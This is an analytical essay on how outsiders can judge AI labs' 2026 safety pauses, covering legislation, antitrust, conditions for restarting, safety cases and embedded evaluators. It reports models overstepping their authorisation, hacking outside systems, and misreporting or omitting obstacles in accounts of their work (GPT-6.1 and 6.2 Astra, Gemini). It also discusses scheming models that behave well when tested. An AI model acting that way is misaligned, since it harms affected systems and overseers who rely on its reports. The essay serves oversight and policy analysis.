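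This explanation is less cynical than the others because it assumes the danger is real. A company fears lawsuits when its product may hurt someone, and liability law exists to make it pay for the harm. But a company that worried only about lawsuits would neglect harms that no court could trace to it. It would also say as little as possible, since plaintiffs can quote its public admissions.

Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, KTVU reports. Google therefore had reason to fear lawsuits too, but it kept releasing models that autumn, which suggests that such fear isn't enough to cause a pause. But Google's incident was smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, and no state was asking a court to block its models.

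### What outsiders could look for

| If the real reason is | Rivals with similar methods | The lab's next model | New chip orders | Staff | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep improving | Strong, but late | Continue | Move to work on the stated danger | A run that was ready, and a dated decision to wait |
| Stalled progress | Stall as well | Weak | Shrink | Search for new methods | Several runs with poor results |
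| One failed run | Keep improving | Strong, but late | Continue | Stay to find the fault | A run that began and stopped |
| Too few chips | Keep improving | Strong, once chips arrive | Grow as fast as suppliers allow | Make training use fewer chips | A run waiting for chips |
| Too little money | Richer ones keep improving | Smaller and cheaper | Stop | Leave, or move to products that sell | Budget cuts |
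| Fear of lawsuits | Pause after similar incidents | Strong | Continue | Move to preventing escapes | Legal advice, which outsiders will rarely see |

A strong next model is good evidence against a lasting stall. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and had paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. It released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman was selling the model, but Epoch's score supports his claim. Anyone who suspected a stall in August was wrong, though the quick launch also fits the view that the pause was hype.

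The lab's next model is weaker evidence about a short delay. At 16 points a year, six weeks of progress is less than 2 points on Epoch's index, too little to notice when a single release can move the top score by several points. Outsiders can't use the model to tell a safety delay from one failed run either, because a lab that fixes a run and starts again also ends up with a good model a few weeks late.

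Chip orders change slowly, because labs sign contracts years ahead and need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. A shortage of money would show up in orders sooner than other causes of a pause. A lab that had given up on larger models might keep buying chips for a long time.

Staff moves are better evidence of whether a run has failed. A lab whose run has failed needs its pretraining specialists to find out why, so moving them to security work would slow the repair. Anthropic's summer transfers included pretraining researchers. According to Fortune, the company began transferring product engineers in April, three months before it disclosed its models' break-ins, so that move was not a response to the public embarrassment. But outsiders have to take the company's word for most of this, and a lab whose training had stalled could also have staff to spare.

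Training records would be stronger evidence than all the other observations combined. During a run, software logs the model's errors and regularly saves copies of its weights. If a run fails, the logs show errors that stop falling or suddenly jump, followed by restarts from earlier copies. If a lab postpones a run, there should be a finished plan, a chip reservation and a written decision dated before the planned start. An embedded evaluator could check these in a few days, if the lab allowed it. Freedom Bunker reports that when METR estimated the pace of Anthropic's development, the company redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic has trade secrets to protect, so the redactions don't suggest a hidden failure, but they make it harder to rule out a plateau.

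### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does not clearly match any row of the table. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the company designed the model to work more independently than GPT-6 Astra and to keep going when it met an obstacle. OpenAI planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, but announced on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, that it would not do so.

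In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing complex tasks, and OpenAI had reduced its "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a job is done. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and turned to outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at telling users what it had done. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point and that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

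The improvement and the fault probably had the same cause. In RL, a model that bypasses an access restriction finishes more tasks than one that stops to ask for permission, and a confident report may score better than an honest account of failure. Unless the grader also penalises overstepping and false reports, training a model not to give up early can encourage both. OpenAI has said only that it would investigate the cause.

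OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was an imperfect standard of comparison. OpenAI had said that it was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested simulated attack in 29.2% of test runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so its result and OpenAI's can both be right. The Citizen attributes the institute's findings to GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently by mistake.

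The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra was both a defect and a danger. A business does not want an agent that uses services without permission and then misreports what it did, and neither does the owner of the server it breaks into. The model's failure and its lack of safety were therefore not separate reasons for OpenAI to shelve it, just as faulty brakes are both a defect and a safety problem when a carmaker recalls a car.

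Whether a safety pause could conceal a failed training run depends partly on the danger the lab cites. A lab that says it is pausing because a model is very good at hacking, or because thieves would want to steal it, is claiming to have or expect a strong model, and could be using that claim to hide a failed run. A lab that says it is pausing because a model disobeys its users has already admitted to a failure.

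The critic who calls GPT-6.1 Astra a failed product is therefore right, but that does not show OpenAI lied. The decision is also weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because a company that cared only about sales might have made it too. Customers would have discovered the fault, and Florida's lawyers would have used it against OpenAI. But the decision also risked losing sales, because some customers would have tolerated an agent that overstepped if it got more done, and Anthropic launched a competing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the announcement.

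OpenAI does not seem to have lost much time. It kept the underlying model for further RL and still sold a smaller related model, GPT-6.1 Sol. On 17 November, 50 days after the decision, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which by the company's own figures beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). That was between two and a half and seven weeks later than an October launch would have been.

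The new model still has the old fault. Its safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the report's finding that the model behaves much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. OpenAI released the model anyway. The fault may be much milder than it was in GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept it after missing one launch. Publishing both models' results on the same tests, along with the limit OpenAI applied in September, would show which explanation is right.

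## Choosing whether to ask for binding rules at the same time

A lab with a genuine pause still has to decide whether to ask Congress for a law that would bind its rivals. If it doesn't ask, they can carry on, as Google did in the autumn of 2026. If it does, critics who suspect a regulatory moat will say that it paused to get a favour from lawmakers.

Not asking for binding rules also has a downside, because they might do more for safety than the pause. Lifland estimates that a legally required wait before each new model can be used to help build the next would hold back dangerous capabilities far longer than postponing a single training run. A lab that believes its own warnings therefore has good reason to want that law.

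### What the labs asked for

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination between labs were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

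By early November, Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill based on its June policy framework, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
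- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above set levels of capability if safety had not improved to match.

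Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and wanted companies to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level. OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause, and that it had paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. According to InfoCom, the post left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. On 21 September, OpenAI had already called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

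### How politicians and rivals replied

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" and thought it might be "a bit of a trojan horse" (transcribed by the journalist Rupar, 2026). Later that week, Vance compared Amodei and Altman to Victor Frankenstein and advised them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), an opinion piece, called this a pose that would leave AI as unregulated as Trump wanted it.

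In his 13 September post, Sacks urged the labs to slow down without waiting for Washington and told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law. He wrote that demanding their preferred rules as a condition of slowing down would "look like blackmail of the public and the political system", according to Townhall.

That accusation fits a lab that refuses to slow down until Congress acts, or one that will restart only when it gets the law it wants. Anthropic's November delay is different because Amodei tied the restart to the company's own progress on security and alignment, so the run can go ahead whatever Congress does.

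Some politicians on the left thought voluntary action was too little. Representative Greg Casar replied to Amodei's November essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. On the right, Terry (2026) wrote in National Review's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

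No choice about timing will satisfy both Sacks and Casar, but a lab can still choose a course that a purely profit-seeking company would find unattractive.

### Four courses

In the earlier illustration, a six-week pause cost a cynical lab $1 billion. The lab gained $1 billion in publicity and another $1 billion in expected value from a 2-percentage-point rise in the chance of a protective rule worth $50 billion.

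A lab could **pause without asking for binding rules**. If the pause has no effect on legislation, a cynical lab only recovers its costs, so it has no reason to fake one. Critics can still suspect that the pause is hype or that the lab's progress has plateaued. They may also wonder why a company that fears a catastrophe won't support a law to prevent it, since labs can benefit from avoiding rules as well as from getting them. The lab also gives up its best chance of slowing its rivals and leaves others to write the law without its evidence.

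A lab could pause first and ask for binding rules later. Sacks promised that labs that slowed down without conditions would "buy goodwill for the next conversation". If that goodwill made lawmakers more receptive, a favourable rule would become more likely, so a cynical lab willing to wait could accept his offer. If the lab asked a year later, it would lose one of the ten years of extra profit. The rule would then be worth $45 billion, and the lab's total gain would fall only from $2 billion to $1.9 billion. Even if half of the pause's effect on lawmakers had worn off by then, the lab would gain $1.45 billion, still more than the pause cost.

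A sincere lab may lose more by waiting to ask for binding rules than by asking when it announces the pause. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), and a lab that waited a year could be too late to influence the most important bill.

**A lab could pause and ask for rules that weigh most on itself.** If the rules earn the lab no extra profit, the only selfish motive a cynic can point to is the $1 billion in publicity, just as if the lab had asked for no rules. A sincere lab still gets a law that binds its strongest rivals, but it gives up any protection from smaller competitors and perhaps some of its lead. Critics may suspect that the lab will accept favourable amendments once a bill is under way, so it should say in advance which changes would make it withdraw its support.

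Anthropic's 14-day wait is a weak version of this course. The company could lose a lot by waiting 60 days alone, which is a fair reason to want a law. But it could promise to move to 60 days when its main rivals face the same rule, without asking for exemptions or time to adjust.

**A lab could ask for binding rules without pausing.** Asking requires little sacrifice, so even a small increase in the chance of a rule would make it worthwhile for a cynical lab. Vance's Frankenstein remark fits this option best. A lab can reply that stopping alone would only give someone else the lead. That is a reasonable defence of continuing to train models, but not of leaving a dangerous RL environment running or model weights poorly protected.

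Of the four options, the best is for a lab to ask for rules that would burden it more than anyone else. This removes most of what a lab could gain by faking a pause, without giving up on binding rules. But outsiders can be confident that a lab has done this only when they can read the text of the proposed rules.

### Permission to agree with rivals

Labs might prefer to agree among themselves to slow down. In the post that Townhall quotes, Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic that they could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to. Each company can make that decision alone without breaking antitrust law, but a promise between them could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade.

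*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that opponents could describe a joint slowdown as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. It reduces the damages that registered joint research ventures may have to pay, but a promise to do less research doesn't fit that description well. The administration couldn't fully solve the problem by promising not to sue, because private companies and state governments can bring antitrust cases too.

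In his September essay, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to talk about safety and had been working together on it for several weeks. Antitrust experts pointed out that the authorities already allow competitors to share information about cybersecurity, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane and the experts can be right about conversations while Holland & Knight is right about commitments to slow down. A lab may tell its rivals how an agent escaped, but agreeing with them to delay the next model is much riskier.

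Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was more worried about companies combining requests than about their conversations. When companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption", he said on 15 September, "all of my alarm bells go off". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules behind a waiver. Gomez competes with those companies, but his objection is still reasonable, because an agreement to release fewer models could keep prices high as well as reduce risk.

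Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would be much easier to abuse than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

If Congress sets a speed limit, the labs have little need for an antitrust exemption, because each can obey the law without reaching an agreement with its competitors. American courts also generally allow competitors to lobby together for legislation, even when it would hurt other firms. Amodei's five November principles do not include an antitrust exemption, and he would have a government agency set the capability thresholds. That makes the November proposal less suspicious than September's on this point, though an exemption would still be useful to labs that wanted to slow down together before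 Congress acted.

A lab that publicly offers to stop if its rivals do, instead of making an agreement with them, also takes a legal risk. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, with using a call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. A lab would have a better reason than Valassis did, but its lawyers would probably tell it to announce its own pause and let others follow.

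### Reading the clauses

Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's essay differ on several points that bear on the moat reading.

| Clause | Draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it | Amodei's essay of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | In the framework behind the bill, developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Frontier companies, not smaller ones |
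| Who tests | Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
| Who can block a model, and when | A federal judge, if the department asks, and only for a near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Regulators, if the risk is unacceptable; they could also block training and internal use |
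| State laws | Overrides some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | States may go further in most areas |

A high revenue threshold weakens the claim that binding rules are a regulatory moat, because it exempts most start-ups. The alternative threshold of $1 billion in research spending would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, but a $20 million compliance cost would be at most 2% of its research budget. The legal site Lawfare notes that Amodei also argued for lighter rules on smaller companies in earlier writing.

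A capability threshold fits the danger better, because a small company can build a dangerous model. But such a threshold can also burden a competitor just as that company catches up. Amodei's speed limit would delay a "much more capable" model, so the law must define the baseline. If the baseline is the developer's own last model, a follower that makes a big jump must wait even though it is still behind, which helps protect the leaders from being overtaken. If the baseline is the best model already on the market, the wait falls mainly on the leader. The second definition would do far more to answer the moat charge. Amodei leaves the thresholds to an agency and suggests no figures.

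OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which raises a different problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, concedes that labs' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published scores come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. A threshold that only a leading lab can calculate would give that lab an advantage over its competitors and the regulator.

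As Diario TI lists them, Amodei's five principles include no separate rule for open-weight models. Developers of these models could wait 90 days and admit evaluators like anyone else, but a regulator might refuse them permission to release the weights, which cannot be recalled once published. Rules that treat all models alike could therefore burden open-weight companies most. The charge that the law is a regulatory moat would be weaker if these companies could release weights after passing the same tests as closed models, with extra tests only for dangers that arise from releasing the weights. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, says open-source AI and China are the issues that divide Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

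The claim that binding rules are a regulatory moat is stronger if leading labs choose or fund the testers, or if there are so few testers that newcomers have to queue. Both versions of Anthropic's plan involve the government in approving testers, which helps, but neither would by itself prevent a queue. A deadline for the tests and a choice of several approved testers would prevent one.

Freedom Bunker reports that Le Pogam raised the opposite worry. He said Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The draft bill partly addresses this by requiring a judge's order and barring other federal agencies from suspending a model, but the essay describes a wider power.

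**Whether states may go further.** A lab that wanted to escape rules would ask Congress to replace state laws with something weaker. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, which is less self-serving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and would let Congress override at most the specific state rules that the federal law replaced.

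Anthropic's draft bill is harder to reconcile with a federal minimum that states can exceed, because disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting are central to state safety laws. In its June framework, Anthropic had accepted overriding state law only where the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposals. The bill might meet that condition, but it could still prevent states from requiring stricter evaluations.

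So Sacks may have been right on 30 November that Amodei's words and his lobbying did not match. But the bill differs from the essay mainly in giving the government less power to block models and the states less room to act. Those changes would help Anthropic, but they would also help the competitors covered by the law. They suggest that Anthropic was trying to limit its own regulation, or to find a bill that could pass, more than it was trying to build a moat. Baker Botts calls the text an early, private draft, so a later version could settle the question.

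Amodei opposes protecting companies from lawsuits in exchange for complying with compulsory tests. He also rejects Sacks's preference for relying on liability alone. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points because he thinks companies' incentives are too weak for liability to be enough by itself.

Amodei favours a fault-based standard, in which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict European rules start on 9 December. A lab that wanted to burden itself more than its smaller competitors could support strict liability for only the largest developers.

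### Admitting that the rule would pay

If a lab supports a good rule that would also earn it money, consumer research suggests that it would be a mistake to stress the public benefit and say nothing about the money.

Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested the question in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003). Participants rated a company that was supporting a good cause. The researchers varied how obvious it was that the company would benefit, and whether the company claimed to be acting only for the public or admitted that it would gain as well. People thought worst of the company when its benefit was obvious and it claimed purely public motives. This effect was strongest among people who considered the company's reasons before rating it. The apparent attempt to hide the benefit annoyed participants more than the benefit itself.

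Later experiments had similar results. Gerdien de Vries and colleagues found in *Sustainability or Profitability?* (2015) that people were more likely to suspect an energy company of greenwashing if it gave an environmental reason for a green investment than if it gave an economic one. Yeosun Yoon and colleagues (2006) studied companies with bad reputations that supported causes linked to the harm they did, such as a tobacco company funding cancer research. This support could backfire when people suspected the motive, and a company did better if it spent more on the cause than on advertising it. A lab that sells AI and warns about it is in a similar position, so it should probably put more effort into security work than into writing about it.

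Amodei has done some of what this research recommends. In his November essay, he acknowledges that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit and that its strategy works better when the company is ahead. But in his September essay, he says that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", while also asking for rules and a waiver that many readers could see as profitable for the company. That is close to the combination that Forehand and Grier's participants liked least. He could instead have said how much he expected the rules to cost Anthropic and its competitors, and which clauses he had included to keep the company from gaining.

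These studies measured what ordinary people thought of a company after reading a short description. Ferguson and Sacks have spent months arguing about AI and are unlikely to be won over by a candid sentence. A cynical lab that had read the same research could also easily make the same admission. An admission would remove one cause of distrust, but lawmakers would still have to read the clauses to see who benefits from them.

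## Setting conditions for restarting, and who checks them

Critics can also examine the terms of a pause. The most revealing are the resumption criteria, which state the conditions for restarting paused work. A lab that decides for itself when to restart can do so as soon as the pause becomes expensive. In the earlier illustration, a cynical lab gained $2 billion by pausing, and the pause cost more than that after nine or ten weeks. If the lab announced an open-ended pause and declared itself satisfied in week eight, it would profit, and outsiders might even believe it had been willing to stop for six months.

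Clear criteria also help a sincere lab answer the suspicion that it paused because its progress had plateaued. If the lab publishes a test, passes it and starts the postponed training run the same week, the run was probably ready all along. If it passes and still doesn't start, critics have reason to suspect another problem.

### What the labs said in 2026

*Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (Qatar Day, 2026) reports that Amodei said in November the delay could extend beyond January if the company had not made enough progress on its safeguards. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, the Associated Press reported. Both conditions depend on the judgment of the company's own executives. Tech Trenches noted this about the November delay, writing that Anthropic itself decides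 what counts as satisfactory.

The main difference is that Anthropic named a month, so outsiders will notice if the run is delayed again. But a date without a test can also act as a deadline, because anyone inside the company who wants to wait longer has to argue for it. OpenAI's wording required those who wanted to restart to make the case. However, OpenAI restarted after 11 days and told the public three weeks later, so nobody outside could question the decision in time to affect it.

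Labs have been more precise about when to stop than about when to restart. OpenAI's standing rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false before they must halt the run. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparable rule for restarting. Amodei's broadest promise depends on what Anthropic believes. He wrote that he thinks AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei).

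### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Several labs once published firmer conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were too weak. The companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by outsiders or boards.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to hold back any model too risky to release until it had adequate safeguards. It also promised to define each level of safeguards before reaching the level below, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025. By then Anthropic was releasing its first model under level 3 and had not fully defined level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October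 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4, though it lacked the detailed warning tests the original had promised.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One argument for this exception is that a lab that stops alone may fall behind without making the world safer. But a lab with a large lead loses little by pausing, so a pause under the new policy would be weaker evidence of sincerity than one in the cases Anthropic removed.

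Anthropic published its original pledge in advance, but the pledge did not bind the company because it could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. A lab that wants outsiders to rely on a condition therefore also has to limit its freedom to change that condition.

### A vague clause and a strong one

Suppose a lab postpones pretraining because it fears someone could steal the model's weights. It could announce its condition for restarting in either of these ways. The figures in the strong version are illustrative.

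| Part of the condition | Vague clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| The test | "We will restart when we are satisfied that our weights are secure." | "We will restart after professional hackers, given an ordinary employee's account, have tried for 30 days to copy a dummy set of weights and failed." |
| Who judges it | Not stated | "An outside evaluator chooses the hackers and publishes its verdict before we restart." |
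| Minimum length | Not stated | "We will not restart within ten weeks, even if we pass sooner." |
| Changes | Not stated | "We will announce any change 60 days before it takes effect." |
| Breach | Not stated | "A trustee holds $1 billion of our money and will give it to a charity we do not control if we break these terms." |

The lab should publish a strong condition for restarting before the pause begins. Otherwise, it could write a test that it has already passed in private. An outside evaluator should also choose the hackers used in the test, because the lab could hire weak ones.

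The deposit has to exceed what the lab would save by restarting early. By the earlier estimate, a six-week hold on releasing a model that adds 10% to Anthropic's sales costs about $0.39 billion in profit. A company that broke a 12-week hold halfway through would save roughly that much, so a $1 billion deposit would be enough to deter it. A lab facing the six-month pause, which would cost $8 billion, would need to deposit far more. A forfeited deposit should not go to the evaluator, who would then profit from failing the lab.

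A minimum length is the hardest of these parts to justify. OpenAI found and fixed flaws during its 11-day pause, and if those fixes were sound, waiting another eight weeks would have added little safety. A minimum is useful mainly when outsiders doubt the test, because it keeps the lab from ending the pause as soon as it starts to hurt the lab. A lab with a convincing test and a trusted judge could do without one.

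A test for a model's behaviour is harder to write than one for the security of its weights. Suppose a lab will restart only if its model never oversteps its authority in 300 test runs. A model that overstepped 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Passing is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. But a model that overstepped 0.2% of the time would have a better than even chance of passing, and over 10,000 tasks a day it would overstep about 20 times. For equally strong evidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the lab would need about 30,000 clean runs.

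Even then, the result applies only to situations like those in the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Redwood Research researcher Alex Mallen said it was "very difficult" to make results informative about other settings. A model may also behave better because it can tell it is being tested.

### Capability thresholds based on perplexity

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or fragment of a word), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, then

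perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. On its main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models, and the company expects another jump in abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76, and would be about 2.0 at the next jump.

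Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it" (NDTV Profit, *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits*, 2026). This is the right form for a resumption condition, because the lab would know both where to stop and what would let it continue. So far he has been much more exact about where to stop than about what would let a lab continue. Reuters reported that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). His one example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and labs could argue for months over whether a new tool qualifies.

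Perplexity is hard to compare between labs, misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and has an unknown floor, as Pachocki acknowledges. Near that floor, a small improvement may correspond to a large gain in ability, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, so a limit that looks only slightly lower might allow far more dangerous models. A lab could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and then use RL to make the model more capable.

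An outside evaluator could compare labs by measuring each model's perplexity on the same secret text, averaged per character because labs divide text into tokens differently. But perplexity doesn't capture the gains from RL, however it is calculated, so a perplexity limit would need a second measure, such as a test of hacking skill.

### Safety cases

A lab could make restarting depend on a safety case instead of one number, and resume when the case was good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the method to safety-critical industries. In November, OpenAI proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level, which amounts to requiring a safety case.

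A convincing case for restarting is difficult to make because it must prove so much. One danger is scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* points out that it may be much easier to reach an 80% chance that a model is safe than high confidence that it is. Suppose a lab starts with a 20% chance that its model is scheming and wants to reduce this to 1%. The odds of scheming must fall from 1:4 to 1:99, so the lab would need evidence that is about 25 times more likely if the model is honest than if it is scheming. Good behaviour in tests falls far short of that, because a schemer would behave well in tests too.

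Someone also has to judge the argument. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers letting labs advance when they have a strong safety case. The paper favors the incentives this would create, since labs would gain by choosing safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. But it argues that because risk assessment is subjective, a malicious or incompetent government could more easily abuse the system. The same subjectivity would help a lab that wrote and approved its own safety case. An independent reviewer would make the case much more useful, especially if the lab had to publish the reviewer's objections.

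### Caps on computing power for AI research

Lifland, of the same project, argues that safety cases are the wrong way to pace AI development for now and prefers caps on the computing power that labs use for AI research and development. A cap would also let a paused lab restart gradually: it could begin with half of its former research computing and raise the limit as it passed each test.

A cap on chips is easier to check than a safety argument, because chips can be counted and a breach is easier to define. But as shown earlier, outsiders can estimate how many chips a lab has from its accounts and electricity use, but cannot easily see what the chips are used for. An evaluator would need the lab's records of computing jobs and would have to decide which jobs count as research, because a lab could label an experiment as product testing or safety work.

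A cap also weakens as methods improve. If a lab halves its research computing and then finds a way to get the same result from half as many chips, it is back to its old speed. Caps don't reward labs for choosing safer but less efficient methods either, since those methods use up more of the allowance. Caps are therefore better for delaying development than for showing that a lab has fixed a particular danger.

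### Embedded evaluators

All these checks need someone who can see inside the lab. In a September essay, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments". But in the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that the article did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

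On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms it had agreed with METR. Six METR employees have roughly the same company computers, office space and access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

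METR is the only evaluator on these terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but see less than METR does.

OpenAI was further behind, and in mid-October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell an evaluator less. METR had proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, which would help.

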